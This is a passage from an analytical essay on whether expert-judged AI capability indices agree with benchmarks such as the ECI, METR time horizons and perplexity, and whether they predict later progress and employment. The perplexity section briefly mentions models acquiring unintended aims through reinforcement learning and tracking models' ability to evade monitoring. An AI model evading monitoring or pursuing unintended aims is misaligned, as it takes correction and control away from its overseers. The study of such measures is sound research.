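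A total is still useful for following a trend, provided the domains, their weights and the rule for combining them stay fixed and the publisher gives the range of totals from the sensitivity tests. It should come after the profile of domain scores.

A profile still has the problem of combining scores, because each domain score is itself a total. GPT-5's 6 out of 10 for auditory processing consisted of full marks for recognising speech, two thirds of the marks for its voice, and none for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing speech sounds. Someone choosing a transcription service would want the score for recognising speech, and would be misled by the 6.

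## Whether the ratings agree with direct measurement

Rating each ability separately allows a check that a single overall rating does not. Ratings of AI's language ability should rise and fall with results on language tests (convergent validity), and they should track those results more closely than they track results on tests of robot hands (discriminant validity). Ratings that meet only the first condition may just reflect experts' belief that AI is getting better.

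### Two abilities measured in two ways

Suppose a panel rates 20 AI systems on language and on manipulation, and researchers also test the same systems on both. Psychologists arrange the resulting correlations in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. These figures are invented:

| | Language, rated | Manipulation, rated | Language, tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, rated | 0.80 | | |
| Language, tested | 0.70 | 0.50 | |
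| Manipulation, tested | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The ratings correlate with tests of the same ability at 0.70 for language and 0.60 for manipulation. Both figures are higher than the correlations between a rating of one ability and a test of the other (0.50 and 0.25), which is encouraging. However, the experts' ratings of the two abilities correlate with each other at 0.80, while the test scores correlate at only 0.20. Perhaps experts who are impressed by a system's conversation assume that it is also good at manipulation. These ratings would be a fair guide to which system is better at language, but they would not reliably show how uneven a system's abilities are.

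Unreliable measures can't correlate highly even when they measure the same thing. The observed correlation is roughly

r = r_true × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the test)

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the test 0.9, the highest correlation to expect between them is 0.67. A correlation of 0.60 would then be close to perfect agreement, so any such comparison should include the index's reliability.

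The OECD's panel and the Singularity Index's panel rate AI in general, so neither provides ratings of 20 systems to correlate with direct measurements. The OECD's older studies are more useful because experts rated AI separately on each test question. Researchers could give those questions to an AI system and see whether it fails the ones on which the experts rated AI lowest.

### The OECD's ratings beside test results

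Nobody appears to have published a question-by-question comparison of the expert ratings with the measured performance of a system from the same date as the ratings. The nearest substitute is to compare the OECD's overall figures with the MMLU scores reported in the newsletter Understanding AI. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Date of rating | OECD experts' rating of AI | Language model's score on MMLU |
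|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80% of adult literacy questions, 66% of numeracy questions | GPT-3 (2020): 43.9% |
| 2022 | School science: 78% on easy questions, 62% on medium, 56% on hard | GPT-4 (2023): 86.4% |

The experts seem to have overrated AI in 2021 and underrated it in 2022, but the evidence doesn't firmly support either conclusion. The adult literacy test uses everyday documents and is easier than a law or medicine exam. The 2022 figures are average confidence, not the share of questions answered. The experts were also judging systems built for the test, while the language models were general systems not built for MMLU.

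The dates of the rating and the test matter as much as their content. The score rose by 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or roughly 15 points a year. An accurate panel could therefore look about 15 points too pessimistic if the test was taken a year after the rating.

A developer that has kept its models from 2021 and 2022 could still run the proper comparison. A stored model can't have learned from material published after its training, so the delay wouldn't affect the results. They would be most interesting for numeracy, where they might show whether the experts who imagined narrow tools or those who imagined one general system were closer to what a real system could do.

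### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The OECD's newer scales cover whole abilities, so a fair comparison needs direct measures that are also broad. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks. These scores cannot simply be averaged, because no model has been tested on every benchmark and some benchmarks are much harder than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, handles both problems with item response theory, the family of models V-Dem uses to combine its experts' ratings.

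Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a slope α that reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 150 should score 82%. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks, much as V-Dem compares countries through experts who rate more than one country.

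The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience and states that absolute values mean nothing by themselves. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2, from the AI company Anthropic, a record score of 174. The step from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 (24 points) was therefore 1.2 times the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (20 points), and this ratio would be the same with any other pair of anchors. Fable 5.2's score is 16% higher than GPT-5's, but this doesn't mean it is 16% more capable, because that percentage would change with the anchors.

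Even the ratio depends on treating a 10-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, as Epoch does, at least in theory. The data only show which models do better on which benchmarks, and the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but stretch the top of the scale. The ECI still has a better claim to equal intervals than the OECD's five levels, since it at least derives its intervals from a stated model.

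There is some evidence that the ECI measures more than the particular benchmarks in it. It agrees fairly well with results on Hernández-Orallo's sequence test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also compares it with the time horizon, the nonprofit evaluator METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Both show progress accelerating in 2024, the ECI by 90% in April and the time horizon by 40% in October. This evidence of validity is modest because the ECI and the time horizon follow the same few companies' models, and the sequence test covered only twelve models.

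### Four abilities and nine human groups

A single capability score also assumes that one ordering of models and benchmarks is enough. This assumption fails when people are included in the comparison. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single score can't rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

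In 2026, researchers extended the ECI to four abilities and added nine human reference groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts. They named each ability based on the benchmarks that define it. The results describe AI at the end of August 2026.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
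| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Reading and general knowledge | Unclear, as nobody tested the newest models |

The four-ability version predicted scores the researchers had held back much better than the one-ability version did. This is good evidence that the ECI leaves out real differences between systems, but weaker evidence for these particular four abilities. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, about six scores each. They got different abilities from repeated runs until they added assumptions, such as that experts do at least as well as average people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Every model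 since 2023 beats the human groups on the science ability, which probably reflects how much models remember more than how well they do research.

An expert-judged index is better compared with the four-ability version than with the ECI's total. The OECD rated AI in November 2024, and the best ECI score has since risen by about 37 points. Because the ECI's benchmarks involve little physical work, a new round of OECD ratings should show clear gains in problem solving and knowledge, while the manipulation rating should rise only as far as robots have improved on physical tests. If all nine ratings rose by the same amount, I would suspect that the experts were rating AI's reputation.

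### Time horizons and freelance projects

METR's time horizon expresses AI capability in a unit that people can understand, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work because it uses freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. AI agents attempt the projects, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's.

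| Measure | Unit | Earlier value | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Points on an arbitrary scale | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 174 |
| Time horizon | Hours of skilled human work | About 1 (March 2025) | Up to 27 |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects done as well as a professional | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

The current time horizon comes from METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Anthropic published the 41.3% figure when it released Claude Fable 5.2.

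All three measures have risen steeply, but they don't convert neatly into one another. When the ECI came out, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. The best ECI score was about 143 for most of March 2025, so at that rate a rise to 174 would mean about six doublings of the time horizon, from one hour to more than 70. METR's highest figure is 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Either the relation has changed or the new tasks give lower figures than the old ones would have. Comparing an expert panel's ratings with the time horizon alone could therefore give a different result from comparing them with the ECI.

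The measures also differ in how sensitive they are at different levels of capability. In Anthropic's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, half of Fable 5.2's score, although the two models are only 5 points apart on the ECI (169 and 174). These results are compatible because a benchmark with an S-shaped curve is most sensitive near the middle, where a small gain in capability can produce a large gain in score. A panel that raised its rating of AI slightly in November 2026 would have agreed with the ECI but seemed to badly underestimate the gain on the Remote Labor Index.

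### Why benchmarks are poor standards

When an expert panel disagrees with a benchmark, the panel may be right. Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks come with no evidence of validity, and even a well-made benchmark is useful for only a limited time. Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

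Guessing distorts the bottom of the scale in the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* corrects one benchmark for both effects with

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate)

MMLU has four options per question, so the guessing rate is 25%. If scores are rescaled so that 25% becomes 0% and a maximum of 93% becomes 100%, GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 28% and GPT-4's 86.4% becomes 90%. That increase covered most of the test's usable range in three years. On the ECI's curve, a model at 174 would score 99.4% on the imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140, and a model at 180 would score 99.8%. A handful of faulty questions would hide that gap.

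METR says in a title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason may be the amount of human work that harder tests require, since timing five skilled people on a single 27-hour task takes 135 hours. With few long tasks, estimates become imprecise. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that test tasks are tidier than real work.

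Published test results can also describe models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. The median paper's best model was 10.45 ECI points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the evaluation. The frontier was rising by about 14 points a year, so this gap represents about nine months of progress, and publication adds a further delay. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

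The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their evaluation, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or three months. The estimated dates may be too late, or researchers careful enough to report a date may also choose newer models. In either case, experts who learn about AI mainly from journals will tend to underrate it, and the scores in a benchmark table copied from journals will tend to be too low.

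### Judgement without tests

The decline of benchmarks strengthens the original argument for asking experts. If old tests are saturated and new ones are slow and expensive, a panel may be the only source that can keep up. Experts can also consider qualities that no benchmark measures, such as whether an agent's code is easy to maintain. METR reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so ignoring those tasks would leave out part of the progress.

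The reply is that without direct tests, there is also no way to check the experts. A panel could be accurate about language in 2022, when there were plenty of language tests, and badly wrong about month-long projects in 2026, and the ratings would look no different. For published numbers, I think this reply is the stronger argument. Ratings in untested areas should at least come with wider ranges.

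The Remote Labor Index partly solves this problem by asking people to judge finished work. A judge can compare an AI system's architectural drawing with a professional's, and a second judge can look at the same drawing. Judges will still disagree about quality, but they will be assessing the same work. A panel that rates "current AI" could do this in its weakest domains by having every member inspect the same 20 pieces of work before rating.

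Where tests exist, their agreement with the ratings can mislead if the experts have already read the results, as the OECD's experts often had. Suppose true capability has a variance of 1 across systems and each benchmark adds an independent error with a variance of 0.5. If the experts simply copy one benchmark, their ratings will correlate with it at 1.00, but with an equally good benchmark they have not seen at only 1/1.5, or 0.67. Only the second figure reflects how well the ratings measure capability. If a company had trained its model on the first benchmark's questions, the experts would also have copied the resulting error.

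The discussions that Baret and colleagues favoured can improve ratings but make this problem worse, because experts tell one another about results. Developers of an index can keep the discussions and still make a fair comparison if they collect ratings before the test results are released, and if the ratings and the test cover the same version of the same system. They should also ask each expert which results they relied on, so that analysts can exclude those benchmarks.

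### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for tracking *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Measuring it requires no expert panel or exam questions. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds for those limits.

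A language model reads a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token)

Researchers also call this quantity the *loss*. They call it the *pretraining loss* when they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model between 2.1.

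Perplexity has nearly all the strengths that expert ratings lack. Anyone with the model and the text gets the same result, no faulty questions limit the best possible score, and the same scale covers a chatbot from 2022 and a system that solves open problems. It is also sensitive to recent progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

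High reliability does not make perplexity a measure of general intelligence. OpenAI acknowledges four weaknesses: companies use different texts and training data, perplexity corresponds to no task that people care about, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows its lowest possible value. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which it admits is a poor guide to what GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do.

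Because the floor is unknown, nobody can convert a fall in perplexity into a share of the distance to it. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 covers half the remaining distance if the floor is 0.60, but 17% if it is 0.30.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The main one is that loss does not depend on *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and get feedback. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which uses the same method with extra benchmarks.

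| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical perplexity but are 22 points apart in capability. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan picked these cases to make a point, and over a longer period lower loss has accompanied greater capability. But the exception lasted almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Perplexity looks like a valid measure of pretraining, but not of capability as a whole, because pretraining is only one cause of capability.

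The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so a perplexity limit would fail to restrict it even though it should. They still think a limit on perplexity would do some good, though less than other proposals.

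The third drawback is more about how the measure is used than how accurate it is. If companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss along with models' capability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

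Perplexity could also help to test expert panels, because their ratings should not track it too closely. A panel rating GPT-4.5 and o3 on reasoning should put o3 higher. If it rated GPT-4.5 higher, the experts would probably be responding to the model's size or the publicity around it.

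## Whether the judgements predict later AI progress

An index has predictive validity only if a reading taken now helps to predict something that happens later. Agreement with current tests shows, at most, that a panel judges the present well. A good forecasting record is a reason to trust the panel's members, but it does not validate the number they publish about AI today. Similarly, a blood pressure reading taken today predicts later strokes, but a cardiologist's skill at forecasting strokes does not show that a particular blood pressure monitor works.

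The trend in an expert-judged index can differ widely from the same experts' forecasts, as it did in the OECD's numeracy ratings. The experts' score for AI fell from 80% in 2016 to 66% in the second round. Extending that trend by five years would have given a prediction of 52% for 2026. When the OECD asked the second-round experts for a forecast, most of them expected AI to solve every question, which was much closer to the truth.

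### The OECD's projections for 2026

The OECD collected projections for 2026 in both rounds. In 2016 it asked only three of its 11 experts (Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser). In 2021 it asked the whole panel, and in 2022 it asked the four specialists in mathematical reasoning for a single answer about the whole numeracy test. The table shows the share of questions that most of the experts expected AI to solve by 2026.

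| Questions | Three experts, 2016 | Later panels |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, level 3 | 91% | 100% |
| Literacy, hardest | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, level 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, hardest | 40% | 100% |

A current AI system would very probably solve nearly all the literacy questions and most of the hardest numeracy questions. The evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have published a 2026 system's results on them. Models score above 90% on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), and MMLU's professional questions are harder than finding a fact in a newspaper article. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than a century. Neither fact shows that a model can read a distance off a map, and GPT-5 was still weak at visual processing in 2025.

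The later panels were therefore right or nearly right, and the three experts were too pessimistic about the hardest numeracy questions. The OECD notes that these three had been the panel's biggest sceptics about numeracy. Their forecast of 40% for 2026 was lower than the full panel's rating of AI in 2016, so comparing the two figures would have suggested that AI would get worse.

This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. A forecast of 100% can't be too low, and it doesn't indicate when AI will get there. GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU in 2023 suggests the literacy forecast came true, or nearly did, about three years early. The later panels also had to predict only five years ahead or less. Some of the experts told the OECD that they were used to thinking three to five years ahead because they do so when applying for research grants.

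### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Two of this panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 looked too low within weeks, including one on the hard problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark of competitive programming. In the benchmark's original tests, the best model solved none of these problems without external tools. In a survey that ran until 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

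The experts' 2030 forecast came true about five years early, but the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% was five problems. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that when the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for one model's score, but it becomes more likely when many models attempt the problems and only the best result counts.

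The other forecast concerned METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

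A simple extrapolation of past trends is a useful comparison for the judgements. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time for AI time horizons of seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* put the more recent growth at tenfold a year. These trends are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds a very similar trend for the 80% horizon.

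| Basis for the forecast | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |
| Tenfold growth a year | 7.5 hours |

The experts' median matches the old trend almost exactly, though this could be a coincidence. After 8 May the horizon had to rise by only another 10% to exceed their forecast, and it very probably has. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but it used newer and harder tasks, so that figure isn't conclusive for the old ones.

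The panel has also had one much bigger surprise. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years, that is about 4% a year. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these seven famous mathematical problems. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes the news of a proof via Claude in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

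A common way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The median expert gave 60%, which scores (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, which scores below 0.04, and another quarter gave less than 30%, which scores above 0.49. One event isn't enough to show which experts forecast better, though several dozen could be.

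### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a survey by the website AI Digest with what happened. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, helped to analyse the survey. Its 421 respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter. Of these, 73% reported some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less, so they were not a panel of senior experts.

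| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
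| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with Cybench the clearest miss. But *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 midway through. o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7%. About two thirds of the respondents on the leaderboard answered after the announcement, so many of them had already seen much of the year's progress on these two benchmarks.

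Respondents did worse at predicting the effects of AI. Their revenue forecast started from an out-of-date figure, since the three companies' combined revenue was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Even from $6.4 billion, the 3.4-fold growth they expected would have given $22 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected public concern to reach about five times its 2024 level, but it reached only about one and a half times. One forecaster, writing for Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

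AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the typical respondent expected human-level AI by 2030 and that the benchmark forecasts were about right. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well, so accuracy about 2025 is no evidence for either group's date. This is a good reason to reject what the piece suggests is a naive reading of the results, that AI is roughly on track to reach human level by 2030.

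### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. Levermore (2023) checked the estimates six and a half years later, allowing a year for development. By Levermore's count, the researchers had expected AI to be able to do about nine of the tasks by then, and it could do ten.

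The total was therefore almost exactly right, but the researchers were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore gives their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 and concludes that they were fairly accurate, since a guess of 50% on everything would score 0.25. A fairer baseline is a forecast that also expects nine milestones but gives all 32 the same probability, 28%, which would score 0.22. Levermore thinks rounding made the researchers' score 5% to 10% worse, so without it they would have scored about 0.20, only slightly better than this baseline.

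The researchers gave eight milestones at least an even chance, and four of them happened. Six of the other 24 also happened. AI progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. For example, they gave AI an even chance of writing good Python code within ten years and of winning at the video game Angry Birds within four. Levermore judged that AI had achieved the first by 2023 but not the second.

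These judgements are partly subjective. The researchers estimated when a milestone would be feasible for a leading laboratory, while Levermore could check only what laboratories had disclosed. The Angry Birds milestone, for example, may appear unmet because nobody tried very hard to reach it.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on difficult benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI later achieved.

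| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, reading of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

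More recently, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR investigated Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, and it attributed most of the increase to AI. The range around METR's estimate is 1.3 to 3 times, so its low end equals the top of Greenblatt's forecast.

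Some forecasts also overestimate AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 69 resolved questions from a public forecasting site. The biggest misses had no obvious common cause, and forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than in METR's tests and the length of the tasks AI completes has grown more slowly.

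The timing of these checks also makes underestimates easier to find. If a panel predicts 14% by the end of 2026 and a model reaches 33% in December 2025, the forecast is already too low. If the panel had predicted 60%, nobody could know that was too high until the end of 2026. A tally of errors in forecasts that are still open will therefore contain too many underestimates. This doesn't explain the results of the 2022 tournament or the 2025 survey, whose questions had already come due.

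Assuming that experts' forecasts are always too low would be an unsafe way to correct an index. Raising every forecast in the 2025 survey would have made those for revenue and Cybench more accurate, but those for SWE-bench and public concern less accurate.

### How to test an index

Before publishing a reading, an index's organisers should name the outcome it is meant to predict. Otherwise they can look through dozens of benchmarks a year later and choose one that matched the index. They might predict, for example, that a larger rise in the index will be followed by a larger rise in the 80% time horizon of the best public model over the next quarter. They could also choose employment or the use of AI at work as the outcome.

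The statement also has to cover what happens if the outcome measure disappears. Respondents to the 2025 survey were asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April, so the question was never resolved. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added a warning in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. An index that used the 50% horizon as its outcome would have needed a new measure within months.

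The index then has to do better than a simple extrapolation of the outcome's own trend. This is a demanding standard. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of the forecasts made them much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. One way to run the comparison is to estimate

Δyₜ₊₁ = a + bΔyₜ + cΔxₜ + error

where Δxₜ is the latest change in the index, Δyₜ is the latest change in the outcome and Δyₜ₊₁ is the outcome's next change. The coefficient b captures momentum in the outcome itself. If c is reliably above zero, the index contains information that the trend does not. Analysts should then check that including the index also reduces the errors on later data that they did not use to estimate the coefficients.

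The equation uses changes because levels are almost useless here. Suppose an index rises by the same amount every quarter for two years while another quantity doubles every quarter. Their correlation is 0.85, yet the date alone would predict the second quantity as well as the index does.

Changes are also more reliable than levels for some outcomes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. However, METR may have hired stronger people to attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time too.

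### What two years of quarterly readings can prove

If the Singularity Index has eight quarterly readings and researchers measure the chosen outcome on the same dates, each series has seven changes. Pairing each change in the index with the next change in the outcome leaves six pairs.

With six pairs, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.5, which would make the index very useful, the chance of a significant result is only about one in six. An observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.93, so researchers could not tell a good index from a misleading one. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 pairs, or seven and a half years of quarterly readings. The same chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 pairs, or more than 21 years.

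These figures assume that the panel measures each change perfectly. Suppose the real quarterly changes in AI capability have a standard deviation of 0.02 on the index's scale, and the panel's errors add noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. Real changes then make up 20% of the variance in the published changes, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.8 × √0.20, or about 0.36. Keeping the same panellists from one round to the next would reduce the noise.

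Publishing separate domain ratings would help more. With nine domains, each with its own outcome measure, the six pairs become 54. These pairs are not independent, because one major new model can raise several ratings and several test results at once. If changes in any two domains have a correlation of 0.5, both in the ratings and in the outcomes, the 54 pairs provide roughly as much information as 18 independent pairs. At a correlation of 0.7, they provide as much as about 11.

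Analysts can avoid much of this loss by subtracting each quarter's average change from each domain's change in that quarter. This tests whether the domains whose ratings rose most are the ones where AI improved most in the following quarter. Nine domains over six quarters provide 48 independent comparisons, enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 more than nine times out of ten. General enthusiasm about AI would not help the panel pass, because it raises every rating together. The researchers who forecast AI milestones in 2016 got the overall pace right but the order of the domains largely wrong, which suggests that passing would be hard.

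The test needs outcome data for each domain. METR has estimated time horizons for software, self-driving and computer use, and found that they grew at similar rates from very different starting points, although the data outside software are less reliable. There are no comparable estimates for social interaction or creativity.

A test of whether the ratings predict later progress also needs ratings that can register small changes. The OECD's five levels are too coarse for this. If AI climbed one level every three years on each of the nine scales, two years would produce only six changes in total. The OECD could solve this by publishing the average of its experts' individual ratings, which can shift by a tenth of a level when a few experts change their minds.

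## Whether ratings of job exposure predict use and employment

Since 2013, researchers have published *exposure* ratings, which estimate which jobs AI can affect. The ratings cover hundreds of occupations at once, a much larger sample than a few quarterly readings of an index, and anyone can compare them with what people in those occupations later did. With 700 independent occupations, analysts would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.11. Real occupations are not independent, since bookkeepers and payroll clerks, for example, respond to many of the same events, so the correlation would have to be somewhat larger.

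### How researchers build the main measures

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced the first influential measure of job exposure in 2013. With the help of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from job characteristics they expected to be hard to automate: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Applying the model to 702 occupations, they estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation.

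Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans rated abilities instead of jobs. As Seamans (2024) describes, crowd workers judged how far each of 10 AI applications, such as image generation, relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension. An official American database of occupations, O\*NET, shows how much each of about 800 occupations relies on each ability. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average,

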